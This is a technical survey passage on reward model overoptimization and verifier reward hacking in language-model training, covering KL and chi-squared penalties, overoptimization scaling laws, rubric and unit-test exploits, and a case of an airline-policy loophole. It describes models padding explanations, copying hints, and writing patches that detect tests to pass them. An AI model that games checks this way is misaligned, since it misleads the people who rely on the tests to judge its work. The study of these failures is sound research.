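A reward model is another check built from a sample, because it learns from a limited number of human choices between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to raise the predicted score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

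Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π₀ is the original model, and β is the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is 0 if the two models give every response the same probability. If the new model always gives a response that the original gave half the time, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

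The KL penalty is mainly meant to keep responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors should be small (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). The intended constraint is roughly to stay where the reward model is accurate, but KL measures only how far the probabilities have moved, so a policy can stay within a KL limit and still exploit the reward model's errors.

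The policy that maximizes this formula gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r/β). Raising a response's score by β therefore multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7. Some developers instead set a target KL and adjust β during training to meet it, which makes β a multiplier like those in safe reinforcement learning.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the judgments of this "gold" model. They then optimized against the smaller models either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses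 and keeps the one with the highest score.

The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − bd)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it takes about 7.4 times the KL of the peak to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

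Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, and its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that aggressive optimization against an imperfect reward inevitably harms true quality at high KL.

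The newest measurements concern how much data a given KL budget needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the true reward can improve by at most about

σ√(2 × min(K, ln M))

where K is the KL budget and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) A budget much larger than ln M gains nothing and invites overoptimization. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 7 nats to the useful budget. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the possible gain takes the fourth power of M, for example a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand.

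In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow very slowly with the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the data barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas. The tests were more decisive for the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so it is still unclear whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

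### A large change at a small KL

Suppose the original model gives a certain response once in a billion times. Training raises this to once in a hundred and scales down all other responses equally. The KL is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of the distance between two distributions. It sums (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y) over all responses, which here gives 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or about 100,000. The table shows both measures for responses that all end up with a probability of 0.01.

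| Original probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.151 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.220 | 100,000,000 |

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making the response a thousand times rarer under the initial model adds only 0.07 to the KL divergence. The same change multiplies the chi-squared divergence by a thousand.

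Useful training often needs far more than 0.15 nats. A budget of 6 nats, roughly what best-of-1,000 uses, would allow the one-in-a-billion response to appear 32 percent of the time. But best-of-1,000 raises the probability of any response at most 1,000-fold, which would bring this one to only one in a million. Two methods with the same KL can therefore differ enormously in how much they expose rare errors. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. Wahi adds that a policy can move a long way in directions where the reward model remains accurate, so distance alone doesn't show which methods are more vulnerable.

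KL restricts the policy just as weakly when it is used as a penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a response with probability one in a billion, and the response scores 2.07 points above all the others. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives that response half the time, because it multiplies the response's odds by e^(2.07/0.1), which is about a billion.

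### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the original model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL.

The proof takes all responses with a reward above some large t and raises their combined probability to c/t. These responses then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL is about

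(c/t) × ln((c/t)/P(r > t))

For example, let c = 100 and let the original chance of a reward above t be 1/t³. The KL is about 0.003 at t = 1 million and about 0.000005 at t = 1 billion. If the chance is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the KL is about 100 at both values of t. With a heavy tail, extreme rewards start out common enough that making them a little more common requires almost no drift.

The average of a light-tailed quantity barely changes when the KL is close to zero. So if true quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, these policies receive very high rewards but are barely better than the original model, if at all. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

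The theorem assumes only that the reward depends on the finished text and that each chosen word or word fragment is added to that text, both of which hold for ordinary chatbot training. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. Texts of limited length have a largest possible reward and hence no heavy tail, but the result is still relevant if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. The theorem doesn't show that training finds these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, and quality may grow too. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL, since a policy that already has a huge reward can make its exploits more extreme and make room for the extra drift by giving up quality.

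They prove a reassuring counterpart for light tails. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β toward zero raises true quality without limit. Independence matters here. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. (The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the score rises. The limit appears to be 1, but either way quality stops improving.)

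To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although those for the larger model on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion exploit, so the researchers also used an attack algorithm to search for high-scoring text. The best text it found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would take 13.35 nats of drift and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find something better.

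These results suggest that heavy tails did not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response, so the responses it overrates most are usually bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

### Penalizing the probability ratio

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for chi-squared penalties. Suppose the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of ρ on the original model's outputs. Then, with both gains measured in standard deviations,

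true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))/ρ

If ρ is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the learned reward rises by 0.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. In the one-in-a-billion example, χ² is 100,000, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the learned reward rises by more than 190 standard deviations. Designers rarely know ρ, so they have to estimate it or try several penalty weights.

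In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model again served as the measure of true quality. Using a penalty mattered much more than which penalty was used. The original model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation among the KL runs, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared.

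For systems that act over many steps, it also matters whether the designer measures drift in the policy's choice of actions or in the states and actions it reaches. One task was to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original in its choice of actions, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the KL divergence between action choices gave a true reward of about −73,400, no better than the original policy's −72,600. Penalizing the KL divergence between the states and actions that the two policies reach gave −48,900, and penalizing the chi-squared divergence between them gave −47,600. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but it could matter for language models that work through long tasks.

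Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the human comparisons. The DPO formula contains the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), and they add the ratio itself, which penalizes both KL and chi-squared divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a KL penalty can let training multiply a response's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. With the added term, the factor is at most about 21, up to a constant.

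An example from the paper shows the effect. The original model gives a response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All remaining responses are worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, which leaves the reward model with no evidence of which one is good. If it rates the worthless one as good and β is 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives that response 96 percent of the time. The version with the added term gives it 0.5 percent of the time and earns an average of 0.497. Raising β to 0.15 makes the KL penalty much safer, with an average of 0.47, so its main weakness in this example is its sensitivity to the choice of β.

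Their experiment also supports this. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Penalty weight β | Passes through the data | DPO | With the added ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
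| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

In the first row, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. The advantage appears when the penalty is too weak or training is too long. They describe these evaluations as preliminary.

### Thresholds and learned costs

A designer can limit the reward score instead of drift. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. Each reward model has a threshold beyond which a higher score no longer means better text. The paper's method keeps each score within its useful range by using a multiplier to adjust that reward model's weight during training. The thresholds depend on how the reward models correlate with each other, so measuring each threshold separately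 can give the wrong values.

Finding a threshold requires some other measure of quality. In a later comparison, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model. It runs training several times without a KL penalty, plots the scores against a gold model, and takes the most cautious threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the thresholds within a single run. Even a correct threshold limits only how high the score goes, so a policy that reaches the permitted score through an exploit still nominally satisfies the constraint.

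In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) train a reward model on judgments of which response is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgments of which is more harmful. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, the same form of constraint as in the robot experiments. A multiplier λ, adjusted using a moving average of recent costs, enforces the limit. Dai and colleagues also keep a KL penalty, which they split equally between reward and cost. They divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the updates. Together, these steps keep the weight of the KL penalty constant as λ changes.

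Like other limits on expected cost, this one lets many harmless responses offset a dangerous one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on expected cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A stricter limit doesn't help with harmful responses that the cost model rates as harmless. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of human safety judgments, the costs of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to provocative prompts shifted downward after Safe RLHF training. But the scores came from a learned cost model, apparently the same one used in training, which could miss such responses. The lower scores show that the optimizer worked, but a separate judge is needed to show that the responses are safer.

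### Controlling length

Reward models often favor long answers, and length is easy to measure, so developers often penalize it. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites research that found a high correlation between response length and RLHF training. It also cites evidence that complexity and assertiveness, which a length penalty does not address, sway human judges.

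For example, suppose quality, length and assertiveness vary independently among the original model's responses, each with a normal distribution, and the reward model gives them weights of 1, 2 and 1. The KL divergence from the original model is then half the sum of the squared shifts, measured in standard deviations. With a budget of 3 nats, the optimizer raises quality by 1, length by 2 and assertiveness by 1. If a penalty exactly cancels the reward for length, the whole budget goes to the other two, and quality and assertiveness each rise by 1.73 instead of 1. The net effect could be negative if overconfident answers are worse for users than long ones.

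Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. They also found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight drift limit can leave the length bias in place.

### Is an ordinary KL penalty good enough?

Many developers could reasonably conclude that a well-chosen KL penalty and early stopping are enough. In the experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, such a penalty prevented the collapse and did about as well as a chi-squared penalty. DPO did as well as its replacement at standard settings, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined. Early stopping requires no new theory, and the 2026 survey's recommended defenses include indicators of when to stop.

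It is hard to know when to stop optimizing. The best stopping point depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the optimization method, so a KL budget that worked in one run may be wrong for the next. A larger reward model can serve as a guide, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough optimization, their larger model could be hacked too. Human judgments of new responses are more reliable but expensive.

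An average can also hide rare failures. If 1 percent of responses become worse by three standard deviations, average quality falls by 0.03 standard deviations, which is about the random error in an average over 1,000 test responses. Early stopping based on that average would probably miss the change. This may be acceptable for a chatbot whose worst responses are merely unhelpful, but if one response in a hundred could cause serious harm, the developer needs a limit on individual probability ratios or a direct check for the harmful behavior.

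### Limit or reward model?

Every exploit in this kind of training involves an error in a learned score, since a perfect reward model would need no drift limit. Exploits differ in whether a better limit could have contained the error, and the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for the exploited responses is a good indication of this. If training has made those responses millions of times more likely, the limit failed, because it let the policy concentrate on text that was almost absent from the reward model's training data. A chi-squared penalty or a cap on the ratio addresses this.

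If the ratios are modest, the reward model is mainly at fault. A preference for long or assertive answers affects text that the original model already produces often, so a limit strict enough to suppress it would also prevent most useful learning. The same is true of a cost model that underrates a common kind of harm. Correcting these errors requires better data or a better model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models so that an error in one has less influence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects for their high scores, while still predicting the human comparisons accurately. This method can correct only errors that appear in the policy's samples during training.

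## Verifiers that check only part of the requirement

When a program can check a language model's answers, developers can train the model without a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) compares each response with a known answer or runs the response's code against unit tests, which try the code on chosen inputs. A response that passes usually earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, so training raises the probability of passing.

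A verifier can check every item correctly and still cover only part of the requirement. Unit tests check only some inputs, so at best they are a relaxation of the requirement, and many real suites also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4 percent of them rejected correct solutions.

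*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. After training, the models often just listed each example's label, and the checker accepted the list because it compared only the labels. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A response can meet every criterion and still contain a false statement that none of them covers.

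### Scoring an explanation exactly

For most such tasks, nobody can compute the true reward, so researchers use more tests or better judges to look for hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward.

An access-control policy allows or blocks actions, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, and an ordered list of rules determines the decision for each combination. A language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and its task is to explain the decision in a few sentences.

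A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Because the number of possible requests is finite and small, a program can find every minimal sufficient reason for every decision. The exact score then combines two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is

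2PR/(P + R)

minus deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. If a decision has one minimal reason with three features, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that adds five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed verifier. The outcome check tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency check measures how close the cited features come to settling the decision, and the recall check uses R alone. A noisy check randomly flips some features between cited and uncited. Of the other three, one merges similar features into one category, one applies a policy with a rule missing, and one relies on a language model to identify the cited features.

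They trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. They also computed the exact score for every explanation, but used it for training only in the control runs.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on prepared explanations, some accurate, some padded and some incomplete. They measured its selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. They also measured the gap, which is the verifier's score minus the true score, averaged over the explanations. They call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

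Suppose three explanations have true scores of 1, 0.55 and 0.2, and a verifier scores them 1, 1 and 0.6. It ties one pair and ranks the other two pairs correctly. The tie counts as half an error, so the verifier's selection error is 0.5/3, or 17 percent. Its gap is +0.28.

The model's true score before training was 0.731, measured on 96 requests under policies it never saw in training. Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs.

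| Training check | Selection error | Gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Merged categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
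| Outcome | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra citations. Once the cited features settle a decision, citing more does not lower the score under this check, and it makes it less likely that a necessary feature is missing. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 even though the explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a length penalty would not have caught the padding. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a sufficiency score of 1 but a true score of 0.55.

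The model learned almost nothing from the outcome check. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually earned the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe random noise as diluting the learning signal. That fits the 5 percent rate but understates the harm at higher rates, which left the model below its starting score and about as bad as the sufficiency check did. The noisy scores ended near 0.5 or lower, which at least gave some warning. The result also depends on the optimizer. With an earlier training recipe that used larger steps and no cap on updates, the 15 percent run collapsed to 0.083, and one run fell to 0.401 even with the exact score.

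Merging categories or deleting a rule did little or no harm. In one policy, deleting the most influential rule changed 10 percent of decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042. Training depends on score differences within a group, so a verifier can get every score wrong and still be useful if it mostly gets the order right.

For the same reason, the sign of the gap can mislead. Subtracting 0.3 from every sufficiency score would change the gap from +0.185 to −0.115, making the verifier pessimistic by definition, but would not change training. The sign also depends on which explanations are sampled. The language-model judge was pessimistic on the prepared texts but overrated the model's own explanations at the start of training, scoring them 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the side of pessimism. This helps if the verifier marks down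 particular faults, such as irrelevant reasons, but lowering the average score alone does not help.

They summarize the results with a formula for the shortfall, meaning how far a run's final true score is below the average of the exact-score runs:

shortfall ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

Here β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives a shortfall of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome check, it gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158. The formula was fitted after these runs, so a close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

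### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program for different software and hardware and tried eight more configurations, using two base models. In all ten new runs, the sufficiency check produced a shortfall and citations increased. The shortfall exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs. In a matched comparison, the recall check did more damage (0.122) than the sufficiency check (0.083). The outcome check again prevented most updates, and a missing rule and merged categories again made almost no difference.

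In the replication, the sufficiency shortfalls were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. About two-thirds of the original shortfall was improvement that the exact score produced and the sufficiency check didn't, so the smaller shortfalls don't necessarily mean that training made the explanations worse.

Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the length of training did not explain the discrepancy. Giving the weaker model a better start raised its shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence to exploit the check. But a better start made little difference to the other model. Both values of β fell by more than two-thirds. β was still 3.2 times as high for optimistic verifiers, but the uncertainty interval for that ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

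In a test on five real access policies, the padding model had the highest average score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. The differences in average score were within the margin of error, but the result shows that the exact score can reward padding too. Although the program computes the score exactly, the formula is only a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

### When accepted errors multiply

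A model's pass rate can rise while its share of correct answers falls. Suppose 80 percent of a model's responses pass and 30 percent of those are wrong, so 56 percent of all responses are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 90 percent but 40 percent of the passing responses are now wrong, only 54 percent of all responses are correct.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the share of accepted errors to grow. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact slope of the pass rate in tiny steps. Let h, c and n be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses. If q is the share of errors among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

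(h − c)·(c − n) + q‖h − c‖² > 0

The product (h − c)·(c − n) is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. The term with q is never negative and reflects the rewards that errors already receive, so a larger share of errors pushes training further toward them.

If a model chooses among three responses, one of each kind, and training can adjust a separate parameter for each, the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0. Training then raises the ratio of errors to correct responses only if errors are already more common. Now suppose the responses are explanations citing 1, 3 and 8 features. The verifier rejects the shortest and accepts the other two, although the longest is padded and only the middle one is correct. If training can adjust only the model's overall tendency to cite more features, the condition becomes 10 + 25q >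 0. This always holds, so padded explanations increase relative to correct ones even when they are very rare. Once the average number of features cited exceeds three, correct explanations become less common while the pass rate keeps rising.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of responses and rewards isn't enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. If a program passes its tests, the record is the same whether or not the program fails on untested inputs. A drift penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it uses only the policy and the verifier. A person who reads the code can often do better, because their knowledge of programming gives them extra information about correctness.

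Their language-model experiment was designed to make the exploit easy. A small model must replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the model's initial training includes examples of copying the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4 percent of test answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

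Their remedy is to have an auditor label some accepted responses and to push the model away from the wrong ones. The method removes the part of this push that would change the pass rate, so making errors less likely makes correct answers more likely. The model answered correctly 97.2 percent of the time when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2 percent when a quarter were. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every error the model can produce. Partial auditing probably worked well here because all the errors came from copying the hint, so learning to avoid some of them helped the model avoid the rest.

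### Tests that accept a wrong patch

To measure how often real test suites accept wrong code, Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8 percent on average. One patch skipped the repair whenever it detected that a particular test was calling it. Another changed the security settings only for the file names in the test.

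Some of these differences may not matter, because a bug report often leaves details open. In just 21.8 percent of tasks, Sonnet 5.5 produced a difference on an input that the report describes. Comparing the patches with the reference is still necessary. Without it, the Sonnet 4 figure would have been 28.6 percent, because it would have included three tasks where the model's only passing "exploits" were the correct repair.

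These rates show what a model can do when asked to cheat. Rajan also examined ordinary training data, made up of agents' solutions that developers had kept because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task describes, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong repairs. Other model reviews put that figure between 6.4 and 10.5 percent, and no person labeled the cases. Better tests also need to be written carefully, since 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits failed on the reference patch.

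Weak tests don't always lead to a worse model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred stronger ones. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by 0.20 percentage points on new tasks, and the analysis, planned in advance, ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points for the stronger tests. Yet about 48 percent of the programs that passed only the weak tests were really wrong. (The stronger tests had rejected the others for reasons that did not amount to a bug.)

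The share of accepted errors did not grow during training, and the same wrong outputs already appeared in samples from the untrained model. The 55 wrong programs in the largest category of errors were all different. This fits the condition of Moya and colleagues, because no single change to the model makes all the errors more likely if they have little in common. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training. In a separate experiment that Zhang summarizes, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false passes in arithmetic could stall training or make it collapse.

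### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that three more capable reference models all rejected.

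This share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. The most common mistake was to credit a response for meeting a two-part criterion when it met only one part. Developers keep using weak judges partly because strong ones are more expensive. *No Free Checker* by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, similarly finds that checks that use fewer resources and run more often are less trustworthy.

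Training with a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. Judges given the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights, so they mostly rewarded answers for including things, much like the recall check for access decisions. A criterion that deducts points for false or irrelevant statements would serve as the precision check.

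*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random subset of the criteria to make rubrics harder to exploit. If the criteria have equal weights and the subsets have a fixed size, the average score over many subsets equals the score on the full rubric. The method can therefore make a fixed template less reliable, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Changing a prompt can be enough to exploit a judge, without training the model's parameters. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised the pass rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

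### A forbidden change in two permitted steps

A model can follow every sentence of a rule written in ordinary language and still exploit a gap in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language model Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. The airline's policy prohibits flight changes in basic economy but allows them in higher cabins, and it lets basic economy passengers change cabin. When customers asked to change a basic economy flight, the model sometimes upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. In other cases it canceled the booking and made a new one.

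This looks like a loophole if the airline meant to deny flight changes to anyone who bought the cheapest ticket. The two steps together then produce the outcome the rule was meant to prevent, and a verifier that checks each step separately misses it. The system card describes the behavior as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", though it adds that similar behavior could count as reward hacking in other contexts. There are good reasons to call the route legitimate. The policy expressly permits both steps, the customer pays for the upgrade, and charging more for flexibility is a normal reason to offer several fares. A human agent might well suggest it too. The case is weaker if the customer then moves back to basic economy, an option the system card also mentions,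 and gets the price difference back, because the airline would then have provided the flexibility for free.

The model was not exploiting the benchmark's score, since the expected answer was a refusal and the grader marked these solutions as failures. Its reasoning also included sympathetic remarks about customers in distress. On a corrected version of the airline test, the model's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, although the corrections also fixed unrelated errors.

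Anthropic found that the behavior disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. A rule that prohibits an outcome blocks routes its author has not thought of, but it can also forbid too much. Read literally, this policy would stop a passenger who upgraded for comfort last month from changing the flight today. An airline that wants to sell upgrades that allow later changes has to write that exception into the policy.

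## Constraints built into the form of the solution

The airline could also have built its rule into the booking system by disabling flight changes on every ticket first sold as basic economy. The model then couldn't have changed the flight by upgrading the ticket first, however it read the policy, though it could still have cancelled and rebooked unless the airline blocked that too. Penalties and checks respond after the optimizer has proposed a violation, while a restriction built into the form of the solution prevents it from proposing one.

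### Searching over unrestricted numbers

Suppose an optimizer must divide a budget among three items, so the shares have to be positive and sum to 1. It can search over three unrestricted numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and convert them into shares with softmax, the operation from the GPU kernel tests. For z = (2, 1, 0), the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In exact arithmetic, every z gives valid shares, so the search needs no constraint. This technique is called reparametrization. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), does the same for a single number that must stay between 0 and 1.

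No finite z makes a share exactly 0, so if the best plan spends everything on one item, the search can only approach it. A share that has fallen too low also recovers slowly, because the derivative of pᵢ with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is about 0.001 when the share is 0.001. Most constraints have no such convenient formula.

### Moving each proposal to a feasible point

Projection replaces a proposal with the nearest feasible point. For one linear constraint, aᵀy ≤ b, it subtracts

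a × max(0, aᵀy − b) / ‖a‖²

from y. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the example of two outputs, the first of which must be at least as large as the second. The projection moves (3, 5) to (4, 4).

With several constraints, there is generally no formula for the nearest feasible point. HardNet uses a formula for a feasible point that may not be the nearest. The constraints must be linear, independent of one another, and possible to satisfy all at once. There can therefore be no more constraints than outputs, counting an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity as one constraint. Min and Azizan prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

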